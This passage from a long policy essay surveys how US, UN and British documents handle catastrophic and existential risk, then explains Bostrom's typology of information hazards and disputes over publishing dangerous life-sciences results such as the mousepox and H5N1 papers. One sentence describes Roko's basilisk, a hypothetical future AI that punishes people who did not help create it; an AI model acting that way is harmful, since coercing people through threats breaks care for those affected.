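Congress asked for an expert estimate of the cumulative risk over 30 years. Willis and colleagues left this out of their list of the Act's tasks, and their summary contains no such figure. They argue that the evidence on many of the threats is too limited, and that surveys of experts would help little with risks that are very new or poorly understood. They add that the six threats arise from such different processes that comparing them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

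Their figures put the chance of a supereruption at one in 15,000 per year, or roughly 0.2 per cent over 30 years, and that of a 3 km asteroid impact at about three in a million over the same period. For nuclear war, the highest estimates of over 80 per cent for the century would mean nearly 40 per cent over 30 years if the risk stayed constant, while the lowest would mean almost nothing. (Some nuclear wars and supereruptions might also fall short of a global catastrophe.) Any total would therefore depend almost entirely on nuclear war, pandemics and AI, for which the probabilities are least certain.

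This is a good reason to distrust a single number, but a weaker reason for giving no number at all. In the Act, Congress requested "expert estimates", which are judgements, and applied the qualification "where reasonably feasible and credible" only to the estimates for individual threats. Researchers on existential risk usually give a figure even when the evidence is weak, as Bostrom did when he put the chance of disaster at 25 per cent or more. A wide range, with the experts' reasons for disagreeing, would have come closer to what Congress requested and would have shown legislators how little anyone knows.

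Willis and colleagues sorted the threats by how far their effects would spread and how good the evidence about them is, rather than by probability. They think FEMA and other agencies could start planning now for regional disasters that scientists understand well, such as a small asteroid or stronger hurricanes. Planning for global or poorly understood disasters, which more closely resemble the ones Congress named in the Act, would first require new methods and stronger institutions.

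The options for prevention are just as uneven. For AI, they include pausing development until safety protocols are in place, but the researchers know of no credible option for supervolcanoes.

### The annex

Willis and colleagues intended their assessment as a foundation for the Act's other requirements, especially the annex. The original bill gave the President one year to produce the strategy for civilians. The Act sets no deadline for the annex that replaced it, and the later deadlines do not take effect unless the annex is written. Under notes printed with the Act in the U.S. Code, FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of the annex's addition, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

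The duty to write the annex was still in the Code in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's online copy of that part, *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*. It is unclear whether the department has written it, partly because the Act does not require the department to publish it. FEMA's future has also been in doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* notes that the Trump administration and some members of the Congress elected in 2024 have been reviewing the agency's role and considering reforms. The Secretary's next report on global catastrophic risk is due by December 2033.

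## Catastrophic and existential risk in documents of the United Nations and other governments

In September 2024 the member states of the United Nations agreed in the opening of the *Pact for the Future* that the world faces "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The opening does not define either kind of risk. The Pact lists 56 actions on subjects from poverty to global governance. It is a General Assembly resolution, so it states what governments intend but does not bind them in the way the 2022 Act binds American departments.

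The wording took three years to reach that form. Over the same period, governments weakened or rejected most of the Secretary-General's proposals for dealing with such risks.

### Extinction in older UN texts

UN diplomats wrote about human extinction long before Bostrom did. In 1978 the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament declared that mankind faced an unprecedented threat of "self-extinction" from its weapons. In 1997 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on what present generations owe to future ones. In the UN policy brief *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres cited three of the declaration's articles as a basis for committing governments to "the continued existence of humanity". He also counted 394 General Assembly resolutions since 1961 that mention future generations.

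A UN text about extinction, or about people not yet born, may therefore not draw on existential-risk studies at all. The way a text groups dangers is better evidence of borrowing. The 1978 declaration was only about weapons, whereas Bostrom's category covers many different threats.

### *Our Common Agenda*

In 2020, for the UN's 75th anniversary, member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations on current and future challenges. In his reply, *Our Common Agenda* (2021), he grouped several dangers together. He wrote that nuclear weapons had given humanity the power to cause its own extinction, and that new technology, climate change and diseases from animals now posed "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks".

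Guterres offered no definitions. He thought it worth defining these risks better, but not worth waiting for agreement before acting.

Guterres drew his argument from economics and environmental law. Some goods, such as protection from pandemics, benefit everyone, but no single state can supply them. When states fail to supply them, the serious risk that results is a global public "bad". He added that preparation costs far less than disaster, and he appealed to the precautionary principle. None of this requires Bostrom's view that the permanent loss of humanity's potential would be uniquely bad. Guterres did ask governments to consider people not yet born, but he referred to the 10.9 billion births expected this century, not to the trillions of lives that might follow.

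The report "explicitly uses longtermist language and concepts", according to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations* (finm and ab, 2021), a summary for effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. This seems only half right. Guterres used the word "long-termism", but in a passage about helping governments plan ahead, where it just means the opposite of short-termism.

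It is also unclear who suggested the phrase "existential risks" to him. His staff received more than 520 proposals through an online consultation, as well as papers from invited thinkers. The annex on consultations lists several partner organisations, none of them a centre for existential-risk research.

### The Declaration on Future Generations

One of Guterres's proposals, a declaration on future generations, has a documented link to existential-risk studies. In *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations*, Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues (2023) recommended that governments build the text around four themes: a sustainable planet, emerging technology, existential risk and long-term development. Toby Ord was one of the four authors, and they took their definition of existential risk from his work and Bostrom's. They wanted it to cover even very unlikely disasters, and compared this to wearing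 a seat belt even though any one journey will probably be safe.

Hale and colleagues argued for involving the UN much as Guterres had. They said that a country that spends money on preventing a global disaster receives only a small share of the benefit, so every country spends too little. But they added that future generations would lose the most and have no say.

Guterres cited an earlier version of this paper in his 2023 brief, but only to support the claim that today's problems need long-term solutions. He also reported that some states wanted the declaration to commit governments to "identifying, managing and monitoring global existential risks" and to long-term sustainable development. Two of the Oxford paper's four themes are "managing and monitoring existential risks" and "long-term development". This overlap suggests that some delegations had read the paper, or that the delegations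 and the paper had drawn on the same discussions.

In the brief, Guterres went further than in the 2021 report. He wanted governments to recognise "an era of existential threats" and to set up a commission on future generations under the General Assembly. He had earlier suggested giving the work to the Trusteeship Council, a UN body inactive since 1994, but several delegations objected, so he proposed the commission instead. He also planned to appoint a special envoy to speak for future generations. He warned that without a standing forum there would be "strong rhetoric not backed by any practical means of implementation".

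Fiji and the Netherlands led the early talks, and Jamaica later replaced Fiji, according to the Stimson Center's *Preparing a UN Declaration on Future Generations* (2023). People in the field continued to take part. *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 1* (Estier, 2023) set out the views of the Simon Institute, which had also helped produce the UN disaster office's 2023 report.

Governments adopted the Declaration as an annex to the Pact. They did not create the commission, and they only took note of the proposal for an envoy.

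### The emergency platform, from first text to last

Guterres's proposal for an emergency platform shows most clearly what happened between draft and adoption. In 2021 he described it as a way to bring together governments, international banks, companies and scientists during a global crisis. Any large enough crisis would trigger it automatically, whatever the cause, and it would not be a permanent body. His examples of causes included a new war, a nuclear event, a biological attack and technology that had escaped ethical and legal control.

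Delegations liked the idea but asked what would activate the platform, who would belong to it and who would pay. Guterres replied in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), which defined a complex global shock as an event with "severely disruptive consequences for a significant proportion of the global population" and secondary effects across several sectors. He gave Covid-19 and the 2022 rise in the cost of living as two examples from this century.

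This is a much lower threshold than researchers use. The cost-of-living crisis affected more than a billion people but did not come close to killing a tenth of humanity, and neither example threatened human survival.

His new list of possible shocks covered environmental disasters, pandemics, biological agents, disruption to trade and finance, failures in cyberspace, and events in outer space, with a last entry for unforeseen risks. It did not include war or nuclear events.

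Convening the platform had also become less automatic. Guterres asked the General Assembly for "standing authority" to convene it, but he would first consult the Assembly's president, the countries affected and the relevant agencies. He would then weigh how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether existing bodies could handle it. He proposed no numerical threshold. Agencies would lend staff, and the initial money would come from existing budgets.

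Member states still had doubts about the emergency platform. Shortly before the 2024 summit, the Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024) reported that criticisms of the platform had often shaped revisions to the draft Pact. It predicted that disputes over what would trigger the platform, who could activate it and what resources would support it would continue whatever the summit agreed.

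Action 54 of the final Pact keeps the phrase "complex global shocks" and a definition close to the brief's, but adds that an armed conflict is not in itself such a shock. Governments removed both the standing authority and the platform, and instead asked the Secretary-General to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within his existing authority and in consultation with member states.

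The follow-up has been modest. According to the United Nations' progress page *Action 54(a)*, officials set up an internal task team and wrote a short paper, with deadlines in April and June 2025. The paper maps existing mechanisms and includes "conceptual definitions". Four years after Guterres proposed an automatic trigger, officials were still preparing to consult member states about which events would call for a response.

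Even the original platform would have done little about the worst existential risks, because it was a way of responding to disasters and these have to be prevented. Guterres wrote that the best protection was to reduce risks in advance. But a quick response could matter a great deal in a slower catastrophe, such as a famine after a huge volcanic eruption, where export bans might kill more people than the eruption itself.

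### Stronger words, weaker measures

The language about existential risk became firmer as the platform shrank. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, dated January 2024, says that humanity faces "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". The final version, from the same year, drops "potentially", describes the risks as "rising" and attributes many of them to "the choices we make".

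The draft's opening said that the world was closer to a nuclear confrontation than at any time since the end of the Cold War, but the final opening omits this warning. Governments also postponed their review of the Pact by about two years, from the end of the Assembly's 80th session to the start of its 83rd, in September 2028. Cuts continued until the last week. The United Nations' fourth revision of the *Pact for the Future* (2024), dated 13 September, promised 58 actions. The official record, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), shows that the Assembly adopted the Pact nine days later.

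| | 2021 report | 2023 briefs | Final texts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" | "existential threats, catastrophic risks" | "rising catastrophic and existential risks" |
| Emergency platform | Automatic trigger | Secretary-General decides, under standing authority | Secretary-General to "consider approaches" |
| Forum for future generations | Revived Trusteeship Council | New commission under the General Assembly | No new body |
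| Envoy for future generations | Proposed | Secretary-General intends to appoint one | Governments take note of the proposal |

The Pact, like the zero draft, also calls poverty "the greatest global challenge". Under Bostrom's account of priorities, the risk of extinction ranks above poverty, so governments had adopted the field's term without its reasoning.

Another of Guterres's 2021 proposals, a report on global risks every five years, made more progress. The UN published the first *Global Risk Report* in 2025. It relies on a survey of governments, experts and others about which risks matter most and how well prepared the world is, so it measures how concerned respondents are more than how probable the risks are.

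### Artificial intelligence at the United Nations

In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres discussed AI mainly as a technology to regulate in line with "shared global values". He went further in July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, when he told members that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of catastrophic and existential risks. The meeting produced no resolution.

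The General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, in March 2024, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and dealt with harms such as discrimination, false information and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. It covered only non-military uses, so it did not apply to any use of AI in nuclear command.

In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, along with a regular dialogue between governments. The panel assesses evidence but cannot impose rules. Hale and colleagues had recommended expert reports on emerging technology, modelled on the work of the IPCC, but so had many other people, so it is hard to credit existential-risk studies with the panel's creation.

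### Britain's risk register and the Bletchley Declaration

Existential-risk researchers have had closer access to the British government than to the UN. According to a biographical note accompanying an interview by Fitch, Ord advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. *Future proof*, a report that Ord and Mercer (2021) wrote with Sophie Dannreuther, made recommendations to British policymakers on biosecurity, AI, risk management and research into extreme risks.

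In December 2021 a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It recommended a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. The committee preferred the term "extreme risks", which covers disasters far smaller than existential ones, including long power cuts and severe space weather.

The National Risk Register, the public version of the government's classified risk assessment, has a similar range. For each danger, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and score its likelihood and impact from one to five. They used to look two years ahead. The 2023 edition extended that period to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept it at two for malicious acts, such as terrorism.

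This method suits ordinary emergencies, but it cannot distinguish an existential risk from a much smaller one. The highest impact score, "catastrophic", starts at just over 1,000 deaths in Britain, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed everybody would receive the same score. The lowest likelihood score, one, covers anything below 0.2 per cent. On RAND's figures, a supereruption has a roughly 0.03 per cent chance of occurring over five years. A 3 km asteroid impact is hundreds of times less likely, but both would score one.

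A five-year horizon, much shorter than the American Act's 30 years, also hides slow increases in risk.

In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration does not define "catastrophic" or use the word "existential". The governments agreed to cooperate on research and meet again, but took on no binding duties.

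### Why diplomats write about shocks

The negotiations suggest some reasons why diplomats chose "shocks" for the Pact's requests for action and left "existential risks" in the opening, though the UN texts contain no explanation.

Most practically, a shock is an event that officials can recognise and convene a meeting about, and they had two recent shocks to learn from. An existential risk is only a possibility until it is too late, so it makes a poor trigger for an emergency response.

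Governments may also have cared less about the term than about the powers attached to it. They accepted "existential" where it committed them to nothing. When Guterres asked for authority to act in a crisis, they asked about funding, membership and overlap with existing bodies, and he had to promise repeatedly to respect their sovereignty. They would probably have resisted an automatic "existential risk platform" just as firmly.

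A third reason is that talk of humanity's survival can sound like a request for poorer countries to put their present needs second. Member states asked Guterres how duties to future people would fit with duties to people alive now. He replied that there was "no trade-off" and pointed out that most future people will be born in countries that are now poor or middle-income. Using the word "shock" avoids the question, because few dispute that pandemics and food crises hurt the poorest people most.

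Leaving "existential" undefined may also have helped governments agree. Climate change threatens the existence of low-lying island states, whether or not humanity survives. A definition limited to human extinction would have excluded that threat, and a broader one would have alarmed governments that wanted to keep the Pact's commitments narrow.

The need for many governments to agree probably also explains some of the caution in the Bletchley Declaration. A week before the summit, the British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech quoting a warning from AI experts about the risk of human extinction. He could do that alone, but the declaration needed the consent of 27 other countries and the European Union.

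## Information hazards: the definition and the types

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The term describes a way that harm comes about, whereas existential and global catastrophic risks are classes of disaster. The harm can be of any size, from a spoiled film to a nuclear war. A 2009 draft of the paper already contained the definition, so readers could have used it two years before the journal published it.

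Strictly, an information hazard is the risk that information creates, though most people use the term for the information itself. The difference matters because the same fact can endanger some people and benefit others. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, that is usually good, and Bostrom would not call it a risk, but it is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view.

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, because he thought that many of the ways in which falsehoods do harm were obvious. His paper catalogues the types of harm, but he did not estimate how common or serious they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, and he left the policy implications for a companion paper that he hoped to write. Calling something an information hazard is therefore not in itself a reason to suppress it. Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response is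 to ignore the hazard, since society may invest too little in gathering and sharing information even after counting the harm.

### Six modes of transfer

Bostrom first sorted the hazards by what passes from one person to another.

| Mode | Source of the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon |
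| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb |
| Attention hazard | Emphasis on something already public | A debate about defences against viruses, which suggests to an attacker that viruses are a promising weapon |
| Template hazard | A model that others copy | A bad role model |
| Signalling hazard | What an action reveals about the person who takes it | A scholar who loses standing by studying a subject that attracts cranks |
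| Evocation hazard | The way someone expresses the content | A vivid description that triggers a reaction dry prose would not |

The attention hazard is the least intuitive of these because it applies to facts that anyone could look up. Bostrom reasons that an attacker has countless ways to do harm and must search for a good one. A published list of a country's worst weaknesses shortens that search even if every item was already public.

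Signalling hazards can hurt society as well as the scholar. If the best researchers avoid a disreputable subject, or write about it with needless formalism that cranks cannot imitate, important questions go unanswered. Bostrom may have been thinking of his own field when he described this hazard.

### Types by effect

His second classification sorts hazards by what goes wrong, and he meant readers to apply it together with the first. It has more than twenty types in six groups: adversaries, social organisation and markets, irrationality and error, valuable states and activities, computer systems, and technological development.

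The most familiar type is the enemy hazard, in which information makes an enemy stronger. The victim may have produced the information, as when spies steal the plans of a new weapon. Bostrom suggested that the United States might do well not to pursue electromagnetic-pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it depends on electronics more than its adversaries do.

Other types of information hazard do not require an enemy. One is what Bostrom called an information asymmetry hazard. Suppose genetic tests tell people how likely they are to fall ill, and privacy law keeps the results from insurers. People at high risk buy more insurance, so premiums rise and people at low risk drop out, which pushes premiums up again. In the extreme case the market collapses, though Bostrom thought this unrealistic because much of the variation in health is not genetic.

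A norm hazard arises when information upsets the expectations that people rely on to coordinate. In one of Bostrom's examples, rock fans driving to a festival reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a dim memory of the way, with a two-thirds chance of being correct. The first two cars turn right. The third driver remembers the way as left, but two memories outweigh one, so she turns right too, and so does everyone behind her. There is a 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 chance that the first two drivers are both wrong, in which case all the fans get lost and the organisers cancel the festival. The group would do better in thick fog, where drivers couldn't see which way others turned and each would have to rely on memory alone. About two-thirds would arrive, the music would start, and the rest could follow the sound.

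Bostrom also listed a "de-biasing hazard", which is the risk of correcting a useful error. If entrepreneurs and inventors knew their real chances of success, fewer of them might try, and society could be worse off. The spoiler hazard is relatively harmless. Bostrom's father used to avoid the news so he could watch the replay of a football match without knowing the score, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen it live, could never resist dropping hints.

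### The first atomic bombs under both classifications

Bostrom mentioned nuclear weapons under several headings but did not apply the whole scheme to a single event. The first demonstration that an atomic bomb works is a good event to apply it to. The United States tested its device in secret in July 1945, so most of the world learned that the bomb worked from Hiroshima, three weeks later.

The atomic explosion was mainly an idea hazard, because it showed that a bomb could be built but revealed very little data. Bostrom noted that showing something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. A government that knows a bomb can be built has less reason to fear wasting a fortune on one. Soon after the explosion, the American government published an official account, the Smyth Report, which described the project in general terms. The physicist Frank von Hippel writes that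 other countries found the report useful for teaching but had to work out the details themselves.

The other modes apply less neatly. Journals had covered fission since 1939, but Hiroshima drew every government's attention to it. The report's description of the plants that produced plutonium and enriched uranium gave other countries a rough template. The bombing signalled that the United States was willing to use a nuclear weapon, and photographs of the mushroom cloud evoked a fear that a figure for the explosive yield would not have.

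The demonstration's effects made it both an enemy hazard and what Bostrom called a development hazard. It was an enemy hazard to the United States because it helped the Soviet Union. Bostrom argued that a country with overwhelming conventional forces may weaken itself by rushing to build a fission bomb, since its secrets leak and its rivals soon have one too. A development hazard comes from progress that gives people dangerous new abilities, whether or not they are rivals. Bostrom estimated that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed perhaps 200,000 people, and thought that an all-out nuclear war between NATO and the Soviet Union could have killed more than a billion civilians.

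Classifying information hazards is useful because the types call for different responses. Locking up the blueprints reduces a data hazard, but after Hiroshima nobody could take back the knowledge that an atomic bomb was possible. The classification doesn't settle whether the scientists should have built the bomb. Many of them joined because they feared that Hitler would build one first, and Bostrom considered that fear to have been reasonable at the time.

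### Misinformation, secrets and forbidden knowledge

The definition excludes misinformation because it is false, but true information can also mislead people. In an experiment that Bostrom cites, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of how many countries there are in Africa. What they learned about the wheel was true, but it made their estimates less accurate. The truth requirement is also hard to apply in practice, because an editor deciding whether to publish a dangerous result may not yet know whether it is correct.

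A state secret is information that a government has chosen to protect, whether or not its release would hurt anyone. Some secrets are merely embarrassing, and information can be hazardous even when it is available in any library. Bostrom quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that officials gain power from their access to secrets and so tend to see publication as a threat. Secrecy can also be dangerous. *Can knowledge hurt you?*, an educational video script by Liu and Writer, gives the example of Chernobyl, where the Soviet government knew of flaws in the reactor's design but had not told the operators. Had they known, they might not have run the test that destroyed the reactor.

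Dual-use research of concern, a term from science policy, is a narrower category than information hazards. It covers only legitimate life-sciences research that others could readily misuse, so it excludes information hazards involving spoilers, insurance markets or nuclear physics.

The idea that some knowledge is better left alone is ancient, as Bostrom acknowledged. His draft opened with a line from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow", which he dropped from the published paper. In myths of forbidden knowledge, somebody breaks a prohibition and suffers for it. Bostrom tried to explain how each kind of harm happens, without forbidding any knowledge.

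Scientists also acted on the idea long before it had this name. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard worried that a nuclear chain reaction could lead to a weapon, but the British scientists he approached found secrecy in science "entirely alien", according to Physics Today (1976). In the spring of 1939 a group of physicists in the United States tried to get their colleagues to agree voluntarily to stop publishing on fission. As Smyth recounts in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and publication continued fairly freely for about another year.

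### The problem of breadth

Bostrom's definition requires only some risk of harm to someone. He counted medical advances that save infants as a source of development hazards because they could contribute to overpopulation and conflict, though he added that such a risk does not make an advance bad on balance. It is hard to think of useful knowledge that the definition would exclude if it includes life-saving medicine.

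Bostrom seems to have regarded this as a finding more than a flaw, and concluded that information hazards are "ubiquitous, potentially serious, and often non-obvious". Others have tried to narrow the term. A 2020 summary for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, proposed saying "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and advised against applying the label to all of biology. One reader, who had worried that the concept would be "rather vacuous" if it covered all basic research, welcomed the proposal. The proposal addresses cases of vague suspicion, but not the infant-mortality case, where Bostrom gave a specific reason to expect harm.

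The broad term is therefore more useful for prompting people to look for harm than for deciding what to publish. An editor needs to know how likely misuse is, how bad it would be, what the paper adds to public knowledge and what good it would do, and can't learn any of this from the label "information hazard". The narrower types are more helpful. For example, if a paper poses an attention hazard, cutting its technical details may achieve very little.

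People can also use the concept to argue for opposite policies, since a censor and a defender of free speech could both claim to be reducing information hazards. Bostrom ended with two possible responses and did not choose between them. Society could give outsiders and democratic institutions more say over which research to promote and which to impede, or it could commit itself to almost unlimited free inquiry. He thought that perhaps the best argument for free inquiry was based on a norm hazard, because allowing convenient exceptions could erode the habit of seeking and reporting the truth.

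### When warnings and bans backfire

Anyone who warns of a danger also points it out to people who might exploit it. Bostrom's own paper, for example, names several deadly pathogens whose genomes are public. He wrote that the better defenders identify their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. He accepted that this applies to research on existential risk, which might do more harm than good. He responded only with a hope, writing that "one likes to believe" that such research reduces risk on balance.

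Withholding information can also reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The gap in the journals was less decisive than this story can suggest. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, as the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes, and Soviet intelligence found evidence of the Western project by other means.

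The Smyth Report is another case. For its second public edition, officials deleted a reference to an effect that had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from running. Liu and Writer say that the deletion showed Soviet researchers how important the effect was. The Russian translation included the missing passage, so somebody had carefully compared the editions, though that person might have noticed the problem anyway.

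Bostrom noted that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable, and that censorship often wins a book more readers. His example was *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. But he criticised only "clumsy" suppression, and cases like these are a biased sample because nobody hears about successfully kept secrets.

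There are also alternatives to suppression. Bostrom suggested investing less in discovering certain things, or giving people more information when a partial account is dangerous. Liu and Writer point to computer security, where researchers who find a flaw often tell the company first and publish later, to give it time to fix the flaw.

### Which types spread, and the popular "infohazard"

People concerned with dangerous technology have mainly taken up data, idea and attention hazards. The Convergence Analysis summary introduces these three types first, and says that the concept is most often used, and most useful, for large-scale and technological risks. Template, signalling and evocation hazards have attracted much less interest, as have most of the types defined by their effect. One likely reason is that other fields already had names for many of them. Economists had studied information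 asymmetry since 1970, and companies already knew about intellectual property.

The shortened form "infohazard" is also popularly used in a narrower sense, for an idea that harms whoever learns it. The student newspaper FHS Post used it this way in an article that jokingly warned readers of eternal torture from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it.

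Some people want to make the narrow meaning official. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022) that the word should cover only information that a person would ask not to hear, such as the ending of a novel. He would rather nobody knew the genetic sequence of smallpox, but reading it would not damage his own mind. He settled on "exfohazard" for information of that kind, which may even benefit the person who has it while endangering everyone else. He worried that "infohazard" had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" that would carry over to more ordinary dangers.

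One reply to his post defended Bostrom's meaning on the grounds that people in biodefence sometimes use it in their work, and Convergence Analysis called the narrow meaning a misuse. Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, offered a compromise in a 2020 lecture that Liu and Writer describe. He kept "information hazard" as the general term and divided it into three types. Direct hazards harm the knower by their nature, a second type spoils a state of mind, such as suspense, and external hazards let somebody harm others. The popular meaning covers roughly the first two. A search for "infohazard" will therefore find many writers who use Bostrom's word for spoilers and basilisks but would not use it for the blueprint of a bomb.

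## Information hazards in the life sciences

Biologists were already arguing about which results to publish when Bostrom named information hazards in 2011. Journal editors had issued a joint statement in 2003, and an American advisory board had defined "dual-use research of concern" soon afterwards. Officials in the United States and at the World Health Organization kept using the term "dual use" long after Bostrom's paper. Bostrom's term appears once, undefined, in the policy that replaced the American dual-use rules in July 2026.

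### The editors' statement and dual-use research

In January 2003, a little over a year after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, publishers, scientists and security experts met in Washington to discuss whether journals might help terrorists. A smaller group met the next day and drafted a statement, whose 32 signatories included the editors of *Science* and *Nature*. *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003) says that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, in which case the paper "should be modified, or not be published". The signatories admitted that they could not define the information they believed was too dangerous to print.

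The signatories also promised to publish papers in enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. An editor who cuts a dangerous method breaks that promise, and the statement does not explain how to choose between the two duties. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow objected within months in a letter titled *“Statement on scientific publication and security” fails to provide necessary guidelines* (2003). The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reported that there were still no agreed guidelines for when to change or reject a paper.

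Gerald Fink, who signed the statement, also chaired a committee on biotechnology and terrorism for the National Research Council. The committee described a "dual use dilemma", in which the same techniques can serve medicine or bioterrorism. It wanted scientists to look for dangers at the start of a project, because by the time they submit a paper they have often already shared the results with colleagues.

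The government responded in 2005 by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. People could misuse almost all life-science research, so the board coined the term "dual-use research of concern" for the small part that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The category is wider than Bostrom's in one respect, since it includes products and technologies as well as knowledge.

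Federal rules on potentially dangerous life-sciences research covered 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment, according to Chemistry World's *Regulations may overlook studies of concern and needlessly hamper other work*. A project fell under the rules only if it involved at least one of each, so they did not cover a worrying experiment on an unlisted pathogen.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity could only advise. In 2005 it approved a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus but suggested changes to the text, and *Science* published the paper without those changes. The board reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. The National Academies note that some people take the low number as a sign that dangerous papers are rare, and others as a sign that nobody is catching them. Journals do not pool figures on the papers they reject for security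 reasons, so it is hard to tell who is right.

### Three questions in place of one

Lewis, Millett and colleagues applied Bostrom's concept to these disputes in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). Four of the five authors, including Gregory Lewis, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the fifth worked at Johns Hopkins. The paper is therefore better evidence that existential-risk researchers were trying to reach biologists than that biologists had adopted their ideas.

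The paper argues that the danger of a result depends on who might use it, and so rejects the usual debate between openness and secrecy. If the likely attackers are a few well-equipped states, they probably already know any easily discovered result, or soon will, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. If the likely attackers are instead many people with little skill, the same result could give them a step that most would never manage alone.

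Both openness and secrecy can backfire. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and developed its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. Secrecy can leave a well-meaning scientist unaware that a planned experiment is dangerous. A late attempt at secrecy may be worse than either, because a public dispute over a result draws attention to it.

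Lewis and colleagues suggest asking three questions instead.

A result is more hazardous the more it adds to what is already widely available. If an attacker would need several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover matters most. The danger can also grow as techniques get cheaper. When scientists are unsure how bad a hazard is, the authors advise caution, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it.

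Judging whom the information helps, and by how much, means describing the worst plausible misuse and comparing it with the benefit to people working on defences.

Scientists who want disclosure to favour defenders have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They could check who is asking for sensitive details, or publish a discovery without drawing attention to how someone could misuse it.

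The last question addresses a gap in the editors' statement, which let editors modify a dangerous paper but did not explain what a good modification would achieve. But each of the partial measures has a drawback, and the authors concede that some may stop working as science becomes easier for amateurs to follow.

### Mousepox, influenza and a toxin

The mousepox dispute began in 2001, when Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that their modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers worried that somebody could make a smallpox virus that vaccines would not stop.

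The Australian government thought it safer to publish, partly because another team might otherwise make the same mistake with a virus that infects people. Critics answered that the paper could only endanger society. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs for smallpox. Other scientists at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. If experts could have predicted the result, there was less reason to run the experiment, but a skilled attacker would also have learned less from the paper.

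Lewis and colleagues point out that the worst case from publishing the mousepox paper, a release of vaccine-resistant smallpox, would threaten civilisation. They conclude that the reasons for publishing had to meet a higher standard than in an ordinary case, but they do not say whether the paper should have been published.

The influenza dispute ten years later was much more public. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Dutch laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result by another method. The biosecurity board recommended against publishing the two papers in full. Influenza researchers paused this kind of work, and the Dutch government required Fouchier's team to apply for an export licence. Both papers appeared in 2012.

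Opponents said the scientists were creating the danger they claimed to study, and that the published sequences would make an attacker's task much easier. Supporters said health authorities needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. H5N1 had killed 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections since 2003, or about 53 per cent, though mild cases often go unconfirmed. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors", since withholding research to hinder terrorists could also keep the wild virus's warning signs from the people who monitor it.

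The board's decision about how much to withhold was harder because Fouchier had already announced the work to a room full of specialists, the problem Fink's committee had described.

In the third case, the scientists themselves chose to withhold information. In 2013, researchers at California's health department reported a new botulinum toxin, type H, and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They asked the journal's editors to let them publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the editors agreed because no antitoxin yet existed.

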